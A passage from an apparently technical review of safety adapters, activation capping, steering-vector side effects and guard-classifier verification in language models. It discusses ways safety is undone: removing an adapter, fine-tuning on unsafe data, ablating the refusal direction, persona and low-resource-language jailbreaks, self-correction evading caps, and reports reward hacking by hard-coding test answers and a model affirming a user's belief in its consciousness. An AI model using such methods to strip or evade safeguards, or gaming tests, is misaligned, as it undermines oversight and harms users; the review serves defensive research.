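The base model can also change after an auditor has checked the adapter. For instance, a customer might train the base model on company documents. The adapter's weights stay the same, but its input changes from x to x + δ, so the scalar of a rank-1 adapter changes from a · x to a · x + a · δ. A refusal that depended on a large scalar may then disappear.

Adding a second patch can also weaken a safety patch. Arif and colleagues froze their toxicity patch and trained a second patch, against gender bias, to work alongside it. Although half of the second patch's training data was about toxicity, the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer rose from 43% with the first patch alone to 83% with both. When they instead averaged two separately trained patches, the share rose to 100%, the same as with no patch.

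In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how later training shifts the activations of unsafe prompts. For each layer of Llama-2-chat-7B, they trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful prompts and their refusals from ordinary conversations. They then trained the model further with ordinary LoRA adapters and applied the old probes. The probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer.

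Li and colleagues conclude that the model's safety mechanism no longer recognises unsafe prompts, but the probes show only that the old directions fit the new activations less well. A newly trained probe might still separate safe from unsafe prompts, so the information may not be lost. The poorer fit is still worrying for a safety adapter, which also reads fixed directions.

Their method, SaLoRA, restricts what a later adapter can write. They run harmful prompts with refusals through the model and find the 32 strongest directions in each adapted matrix's output. If these directions are the columns of U, SaLoRA multiplies the adapter's output by

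$$C = I - UU^\top$$

which removes everything along them. With a single protected direction (1, 0, 0), for example, an update of (0.4, 0.3, 0) becomes (0, 0.3, 0).

Since U<sup>⊤</sup>C = 0, the adapter provably adds nothing along the protected directions at that matrix for any input x. This certifies the adapter at that matrix but not the whole model, because adapters in earlier layers can still change x, and changes along the unprotected directions can still affect later layers.

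Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct an adapter after its training instead. They subtract the weights of the plain pre-trained model from those of its safety-trained version and treat the main directions of the difference as safe. They then split the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether its input and output directions are safe. The block that is safe on both sides stays as it is. They multiply each of the others by

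$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}},\qquad E_{\text{ref}}=E_{\text{safe}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where E is the sum of a block's squared entries. Suppose the safe block has E = 1, two mixed blocks have 0.5 each and the last has 8. Then E<sub>ref</sub> is 1.5, so the mixed blocks keep 75% of their size and the last keeps 16%.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to handle safely. Li and colleagues trained on harmless instructions, while Marchenko Breneur and colleagues made 5% of their 20,000 training examples unsafe. All the adapters have rank 16.

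| Model | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 | – | Li and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 31.7 | – | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.7 | 60.6 | 40.6 | 1.7 | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 2.5 | 48.9 | 54.6 | 1.4 | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues |

SaLoRA worked well against accidental damage from ordinary training, but poorly when the data contained unsafe examples. The comparison may be a little unfair to SaLoRA, because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues computed its protected directions from 64 examples rather than the roughly 300 used in the original study. Li and colleagues took both their protected directions and their test requests from AdvBench, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

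CSULoRA kept most of the benefit of the training. On a test of following detailed instructions, the Llama model scored 73.6% before training, 83.0% with ordinary LoRA and 79.2% after the correction. The Gemma model did slightly better with the correction than without it. But these results come from one random seed per model, and the safety test relied on a list of refusal phrases without checking whether the answers were actually harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say their method provides no formal guarantee, partly because the difference between the two models also includes much that is unrelated to safety.

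Both methods protect safety training that is already in the model's weights, and neither team tried to protect a separate safety adapter. If CSULoRA were used to protect a rank-1 safety adapter, it would shrink nearly all of a later adapter to about 5% of its size. The safety adapter's update BA would contain only what the safety training changed, but it would have just one safe input direction and one safe output direction, so nearly all of the later adapter would fall in the last block, which the formula shrinks the most. Both methods also require whoever trains the model later to cooperate.

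### Keeping safety in a separate file

A separate adapter has practical advantages even if no one understands how it works. A developer can run the same prompts with and without it and attribute every systematic difference to it. If the adapter makes the model refuse too many harmless requests, the developer can remove it and recover the original model exactly. If the base model changes, the developer can rerun the same tests to check whether the adapter still works. Training a replacement can take little compute. Arif and colleagues trained a patch on 1,079 examples in about 1.7 GPU-hours.

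But anyone who can remove the adapter can remove the safety with it. Without its patch, Arif and colleagues' Mistral model again gives unsafe answers to 70% of harmful requests. Users who can download the weights only have to leave out one file. Merging the adapter into the weights makes this harder, though probably not by much, since 1,000 unsafe examples among 20,000 were enough to undo most of the refusals in the Llama model above.

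A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep users from accessing the adapter file, but safety then also depends on its software loading the adapter. If a server fails to load it, the model still writes fluent answers, so the operator may not notice that the refusals are gone. Sending a few harmful test requests after every restart would catch this.

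## Holding a model to its assistant persona, in English and in 30 other languages

Nobody can test a safety adapter on every possible request, but some methods of applying a steering vector can come with a guarantee that covers them all. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, activation capping, to keep chat models from slipping out of their usual role.

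A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, its default persona. Users can often get around refusals by asking the model to play a different character. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the model is prompted to act as an information broker who arranges insider trades, and it complies.

### The direction from role-play to assistant

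With a language model's help, Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under five prompts for each role, which makes 1,200 answers per role. The team kept the answers that fully played the role and averaged the residual stream over their tokens. They did the same for answers in the default persona. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the difference

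$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar h_{\text{role }i}$$

where N is the number of roles. Dividing a by its length gives a vector v of length 1. The projection h · v then measures how far an activation h lies towards the assistant end.

The projection is only moderately correlated with harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and the other models play a role in one turn, then sent a harmful request in the next. Models further from the assistant end in the first turn gave harmful answers more often in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

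Models also drifted from the assistant persona without being attacked, especially when a simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end for up to 15 turns, but this may not hold for newer models in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some.

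### A floor under one number

Activation capping changes the activation at a layer as follows:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

The developer chooses the threshold τ in advance. Despite its name, this version of the method sets a floor, because it raises projections that are too low.

The proof that the floor holds takes only a few lines. Let v have length 1, so that v · v = 1, and let p = h · v be the projection before the step. The projection afterwards is

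$$p' = p - (v\cdot v)\min(p-\tau,\,0) = p - \min(p-\tau,\,0)$$

If p is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and p′ = p. If p is below τ, the minimum is p − τ and p′ = p − (p − τ) = τ. In both cases p′ is the larger of p and τ, so it is never below τ.

Suppose the projection is 3 and τ = 5. The minimum is −2, so the step adds 2v, raising the projection to 5. If v = (1, 0, 0), the activation (3, 4, 1) becomes (5, 4, 1). An activation with projection 7 doesn't change.

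The step brings the projection exactly to the threshold only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, the projection would go from 3 to 3 + 4 × 2 = 11, well past the threshold. If it had length 0.5, the result would be 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, which is below the threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the operation for vectors of length 1. An auditor can check the length with one line of code. Because computers round their results, a careful developer would set τ slightly above the value that has to hold.

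This guarantee is a full certificate because it holds for every activation at that layer, so it covers prompts in any language, future jailbreaks and inputs containing a backdoor trigger. The auditor doesn't have to test any prompts, only confirm that the software applies the step at the right layer and to every token. Meek and colleagues, for instance, apply the step only while the model is reasoning, so their guarantee doesn't cover the tokens of the final answer.

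But the guarantee covers an activation, not what the model writes. It sets a lower limit on one coordinate and leaves thousands of others unconstrained. Like SaLoRA's guarantee, it doesn't cover later layers, which may push the projection back down. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect. Each layer has its own axis and threshold, so each capped layer has a separate guarantee, and the layers after the last cap have none.

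The proof also doesn't depend on what v represents. The same guarantee would hold for a random direction of length 1, though capping that direction would presumably not make the model safer. Any claim that the cap improves safety therefore needs experimental evidence.

### What capped models answer

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold from the projections of 912,000 answers, some in the default persona and some in other roles. They compared thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The best range was eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B (layers 46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

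It isn't clear how often this threshold changes an answer. If the percentile is measured from the role-playing end, about a quarter of the 912,000 answers lie below the threshold. But Lu and colleagues report that the average default answer also lies near the 25th percentile. This is odd because the default persona should be close to the assistant end. It would make sense if the percentile were measured from the assistant end, but then the cap would change about three quarters of the answers. Either way, a threshold near the default average must change many ordinary answers.

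The main test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a question. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of such prompts. The best settings for Qwen and Llama cut the rate by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, where some of the team work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. The team chose these settings by their scores on the same prompts, so the reduction on new prompts may be smaller.

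A 60% reduction from rates in that range would still leave harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the prompts. The guarantee held for every one of those answers, since the projection at each capped layer was at or above the threshold while the model wrote it.

Lu and colleagues found that capping caused no overall loss across tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. These four tests cover only a small part of what a model does, and a steering vector can shift many other behaviours at the same time.

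The team also replayed a few long conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious, and the uncapped model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose them, and they tested only older models without reasoning training.

Capping can also work with other directions. Meek and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-27B to reduce reward hacking, which in their coding tasks meant cheating on the tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Their direction points from passages where the model declines to cheat toward passages where it decides to, so they set a ceiling on the projection instead of a floor. They report that cheating fell significantly without a comparable loss of ability.

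### The English threshold in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated everything in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) recomputes the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. A language model translated the prompts. The smaller sample was good enough in English, where the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

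The axes of the other 30 languages had cosine similarities with the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The similarity was generally higher for languages that make up more of the web:

| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to English axis | Answers that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
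| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

Suppose the cap moves an activation 2 units along the English axis. Given these similarities, the same change moves it 1.82 units along the Spanish axis in Spanish, but only 0.76 units along the Swahili axis in Swahili. It also moves the Swahili activation 1.85 units at right angles to that axis, in directions that may have little to do with the assistant in that language.

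Random error can't explain the Swahili result. Two separate runs gave Swahili axes with a similarity of 0.886, compared with 0.969 for two English runs. If the true axes were identical and the errors independent, the measured similarity between Swahili and English should be about

$$\sqrt{0.886\times 0.969}\approx 0.93$$

which is far above 0.378. But a repeat run wouldn't expose a bad translation if both runs used the same translated prompts, and no native speakers checked them.

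The last column of the table suggests another possible problem. If the model is bad at role-playing in Swahili, that alone may distort the difference between its role-play and its default persona. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all answers, including those that didn't fully play the role, and found the same trend. Using all answers evens out the number per language but mixes more failed role-play into the averages for the smaller languages, so the repeat analysis doesn't fully settle the question.

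The similarities above come from layer 32, while the cap for Qwen works at layers 46 to 53. Yoo and colleagues found that the gap between larger and smaller languages narrows in later layers but doesn't disappear.

The threshold may be a bigger problem than the direction. For each language, Yoo and colleagues projected the average activation of the default persona onto the English axis, subtracted the English threshold and averaged the difference over the eight capped layers. The average was positive for English and negative for all 30 other languages. A cap meant to leave the normal assistant unchanged would therefore alter it in all 30, and would generally alter it most in the languages with the least text on the web.

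The certificate is as valid in Swahili as in English, because the projection can't fall below τ in either language. However, τ is roughly the normal assistant's projection in English, while in Swahili the normal assistant's projection is below τ.

Nobody knows whether this does harm, because Yoo and colleagues measured the geometry but did not run the capped model. The extra push towards the assistant persona could make models safer in languages with little training data, where they are often easier to jailbreak. It could also make their answers less fluent or less suited to the language.

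Their steering experiment suggests that the English direction still works in other languages. They combined 315 harmful requests with a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, and translated both into nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear help with 51.1% of the requests. Strong steering towards the assistant persona cut this to 22.9%, while steering away from the persona raised it to as much as 57.7%.

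Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. When the team steered away from the assistant, the own-language axes produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers. When the team steered towards it, the own-language axes did slightly better at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest, where it was 1.8 points. These are averages over nine languages, so the gap in Swahili could be larger.

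A developer might therefore keep the English direction and follow Yoo and colleagues' suggestion of setting a separate threshold for each language. The software would then have to identify the language of each text, but users can switch languages mid-sentence.

Chinese doesn't fit the general pattern. It is one of the largest languages on the web, but its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one. Even so, its default persona is closer to the English assistant end than any other non-English language's. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues speculate that the model's Chinese persona puts more weight on following rules. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B, but the team didn't compare default personas with a capping threshold in either model.

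### Refusal directions are more alike

An earlier study of refusals found much closer agreement between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The resulting refusal directions were nearly parallel.

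They then removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer, using the same kind of projection that SaLoRA applies to an adapter's output. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more.

This operation's guarantee is as exact as capping's, because the projection on the refusal direction is zero afterwards for every input. The resulting model no longer refuses, so an exact guarantee about an activation can hold whether the model's behaviour is safe or unsafe.

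The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All of Wang and colleagues' languages except Yoruba are common on the web, and Yoo and colleagues' axes for common languages were also fairly similar to the English one. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests even before Wang's team removed anything, compared with 1.9% in English.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three smaller languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

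| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

Adding the English direction restored refusals almost completely in Belarusian but only about halfway in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English, where compliance was still only 5.9%.

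The depth of the refusal signal also varied by language. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. A cap at fixed layers could therefore miss the signal in some languages, even with the right direction and threshold. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on machine translation, with checks by people who knew related languages.

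Even if languages share a direction, a single threshold may not work for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, and that successful jailbreaks fall between the two groups. A threshold that splits the English prompts cleanly might miss many harmful prompts in German or Thai.

### When the model corrects its own steering

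A model can also resist a steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the vector was active throughout.

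Llama-3.3-70B restarted this way in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved the answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of cases. In 7,892 answers without steering, no model restarted. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so models may recover silently more often.

The model may not need to detect the vector itself, since reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction. An unsteered Llama given that text as the start of its own answer restarted even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer.

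Why the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With steering still on, its continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they had no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text explains about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model.

Prompts can strengthen this ability. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful corrections rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. This might protect a model against malicious steering, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could equally interfere with steering meant to keep a model safe, which they did not test.

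Persona jailbreaks could use the model's ability to correct itself to get around the cap. In these experiments, the corrections brought the model back to what it had been prompted to do. If the model is prompted to play a criminal and the cap makes it answer as a polite assistant, the same kind of correction would bring back the criminal, and could do so while the projection stays above its threshold.

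## What one steering vector does to 67 behaviours

Developers usually test a steering vector on the behaviour they want to change and on a few standard benchmarks. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models on 67 behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on all the others. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the behaviours ranged from giving examples and asking clarifying questions to showing empathy and refusing risky requests.

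### How to measure one side effect

The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in the entry for how steering towards analogies changes empathy, for example, Ong and colleagues computed a vector for analogies in the usual way, from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added it at a middle layer at five strengths, from negative to positive, within the range where the text stayed fluent.

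The model answered 96 prompts, including coding problems, complaints from angry customers and borderline harmful requests. It wrote four answers at each strength, which makes 20 per prompt. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, then judged how much empathy each answer showed on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

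where α is the strength, ᾱ the average strength and s the score. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the matrix entry. To compare vectors with different ranges, the team multiplied each entry by the width of the range.

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 0.1 and the range is 4 wide, so the effect from one end of the range to the other is 0.4 points. Steering at strength 2 adds only 0.2 points to the unsteered model's average score.

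The whole matrix requires 67 × 96 × 20 answers, about 128,000 per model, and the judge scores each one on all 67 behaviours. The measurements are fairly stable. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and steering in random directions as a control moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first. There is much less evidence from human ratings. One team member rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, and agreement with the judge met the team's own threshold for only four.

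### Twenty to thirty side effects per vector

Some vectors did not reliably change even their own behaviour, so Ong and colleagues left them out as sources of side effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that worked, out of 67 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

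Most of these effects are modest, but a few are large and hard to guess from the names of the behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards more secure code raised initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 0.92 points, and steering towards clear explanations of policy raised it by 1.09.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Some vectors make the model elaborate, with more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching, and others make it terse. In symbols, the entry for steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j is roughly

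$$M_{ij}\approx p_i\,q_j$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is how far vector i pushes the model towards elaborate answers and q<sub>j</sub> is how strongly behaviour j responds to that push. This isn't just the judge rewarding longer answers, because length explains at most 19% of the variation.

An auditor would need to measure more than p<sub>i</sub>, because about half of the significant side effects come mostly from something other than this pattern. In the two Gemma models, more than half of the total effect on four core safety behaviours, measured in squared points, also comes from something else.

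### Why comparing vectors is not enough

A check that takes less compute is to compare the vectors themselves, usually by cosine similarity. If the vectors for humour and refusal are at right angles, one might expect that making a model funnier won't change what it refuses.

Ong and colleagues argue against relying on any such measure because similarity scores are symmetric. Since f(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) = f(v<sub>j</sub>, v<sub>i</sub>), a score predicts the same effect of i on j as of j on i, but the real effects can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model more open about its uncertainty, while steering towards openness about uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% have opposite signs, and a symmetric score must get one sign wrong in each of these pairs.

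This argument alone sets only a mild limit. A symmetric score that gets one sign in a pair wrong can still get the other right, so the best possible score would predict 87% to 91% of the signs in these pairs. Similarity's poor performance in practice is stronger evidence. Plain cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so an auditor would have to measure the side effects to know which one to use.

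*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found a similar result for seven behaviours in four models, three of which Ong and colleagues did not test. Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the side effect was 0.29 with signs included, but only 0.04 between their absolute values. Similarity therefore predicts the direction of a side effect slightly and its size hardly at all.

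In Ong and colleagues' data, a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusals. Measuring this similarity is the obvious safety check, but a low value was no evidence that a vector was safe.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) had reported nearly the opposite in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, which raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the models, the vectors' similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in their effects on one type of jailbreak.

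The two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues' figure comes from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, and their reported statistics imply that they used only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues used about 50 vectors per model but no jailbreaks. The check may well work for some vectors and attacks, but nobody has shown how to tell in advance which ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap with refusal causes the damage. They removed it from each vector v by subtracting the part along the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1:

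$$v^{\perp}=v-(v\cdot r)\,r$$

In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 15% to 25%. That is compatible with the 85% figure, which describes differences between vectors, because a quantity can track an effect closely without causing most of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part.

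### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and recorded the activations at two layers, the one where they would add the vector and another four or five layers later. From these they learned two things. One is a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The other is a linear probe r<sub>j</sub> for each behaviour j, which predicts the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast for the effect of vector v<sub>i</sub> on behaviour j is

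$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

W propagates the steering vector through the model, and the probe measures the result. The forecast uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one, so the predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from the predicted effect of steering B on A.

For example, suppose v<sub>A</sub> = (1, 0) and v<sub>B</sub> = (0, 1), the probes point the same way as the vectors, and W turns v<sub>A</sub> into (1, 0.5) and v<sub>B</sub> into (−0.5, 1). Steering A then raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. We would expect no effect in either direction from the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 0.

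The forecast therefore depends on both the vector and the base model. The same vector would get a different forecast in a model with a different W or different probes.

To test the method, the team flagged the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts. The forecast had the right sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of them in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50% to 58%. The flagged set contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, but the forecast had the right sign for at least 90% of those it did contain.

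This is less of an advance over cosine similarity than it appears. According to an appendix, cosine similarity, when used to flag its own top tenth, had the right sign 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, which was not significantly different from the forecast in any model. The forecast does better at ranking behaviours from most amplified to most suppressed. In the main comparison, which covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably, the forecast's rank correlation with the measured order for a new vector was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. On all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlation was only 0.22 to 0.30. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

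Even the ranking needed some steering data, because the team tuned one setting of W on the measured side effects of other behaviours. With a fixed setting, the correlations for the reliably recognised behaviours were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, far below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 possible given measurement noise.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv<sub>i</sub> with the shift they measured in a steered model, the ranking clearly improved in only one of the three models. So even someone who knows exactly how the activations move at a later layer can't yet reliably predict how the model's behaviour will change.

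I think an auditor with a single vector should measure its effects rather than forecast them. Based on the published running times, a full matrix would take roughly 200 GPU-hours, and one row of 1,920 answers about three. Forecasts make more sense for someone with hundreds of candidate vectors, or for deciding which behaviours to test first.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector can also fail on the behaviour it targets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. Even when a vector worked on average, it could push the model the wrong way on individual questions. Two quantities available before any steering predicted how often this happened.

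The first is how well the training examples agree. A steering vector of this kind is the average of many differences between activations, and Braun measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average. If the only two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.95 to it. The differences (3, 9) and (3, −9) produce the same steering vector, but their similarity to it is only 0.32 because they agree much less on a direction. Vectors were more reliable when their training examples agreed more closely.

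The second is how well the vector separates activations that show the behaviour from those that don't. Braun projected both groups onto the vector's direction and computed

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where μ is each group's mean and σ its standard deviation. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

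An auditor can compute either quantity only with the training examples and the base model that processed them, so a developer who publishes a steering vector should publish the examples too.

Braun tested one older model on an easy task, choosing between two answers. Raj found that control over such choices doesn't always carry over to free text. In open-ended answers, steering away from hallucination (inventing facts) increased judged hallucination about as much as steering towards it did.

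### Removing the safety cost

Removing the refusal direction from a vector helped only a little, so two members of the same team tried to learn which part to remove. Their method, CAST, described in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), uses the same subtraction as before, but r is now chosen in training to leave the steered model most inclined to refuse harmful requests. The steered text must stay close to what the original vector produces, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase.

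The tests covered vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
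| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

CAST removed nearly all of the damage and mostly kept the intended effect, which averaged 105%, 88% and 113% of its original size in the three models. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because in the two Qwen models the corrected vectors made the model safer than it was without steering. Subtracting a learned direction can also add something new. For example, subtracting from v = (1, 0) its projection onto r = (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.36, −0.48), which has a component along the second axis that v lacked. If refusal lies in the direction (0, −1), the subtraction has added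 refusal. A developer may find this acceptable, but the correction has then done more than remove a harmful part.

Li and Kasneci note that their optimisation does not guarantee the best solution, or even one that meets both limits exactly. The evidence that a corrected vector is safe therefore comes from tests, rather than from a certificate like the one for capping.

Like any such correction, CAST also protects only what its training measures. Raj's experiments show how much other abilities can suffer. Raj chose steering strengths that kept estimated losses within 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. At those strengths, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not among those tests, fell by an average of 10.2 points. With only 64 problems, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average is large enough to worry about.

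### Vectors that cause broad misalignment

Most of the side effects so far are unintended results of useful vectors. Emergent misalignment, a more serious problem, occurs when training a model on unsafe examples from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors can also cause this. They derived vectors from models trained in this way and added them to the original, well-behaved models. In all six open models they tested, the steered model gave harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, and did so more often than the model trained on unsafe examples.

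Vectors from models trained on secure code caused no comparable harm, so steering alone does not explain the result. Both kinds of vector came from programming tasks, so an auditor could not have identified the harmful kind from the topic of its training data. Stronger steering eventually lowered the measured rate of harmful answers, but only because the text became incoherent, so a low rate at high strength is not evidence of safety.

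An auditor who tested the model only without the vector would have found that it almost never gave harmful answers. Cao and colleagues recommend testing the model with the steering it will have when deployed.

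## A formal certificate for the last layer of a guard classifier

Activation capping guarantees a limit on one number inside a model, but later layers still determine what the model writes. A guard classifier's head is its last layer and outputs the verdict, so a guarantee about that output would cover something developers care about directly. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) derived such a guarantee in *Beyond Red-Teaming* and tried it on three guards. They restricted the proof to the last layer because whole transformers are hard to verify.

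### Why whole networks are hard to verify

Many networks get their flexibility from the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would be linear, and standard methods could quickly find its lowest output over a range of inputs. But with n ReLUs, there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of which inputs are positive. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

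Some cases can still be manageable. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations of ReLU states, but their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. They proved, for example, that the networks always indicate no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. That property is easy to state exactly because the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course.

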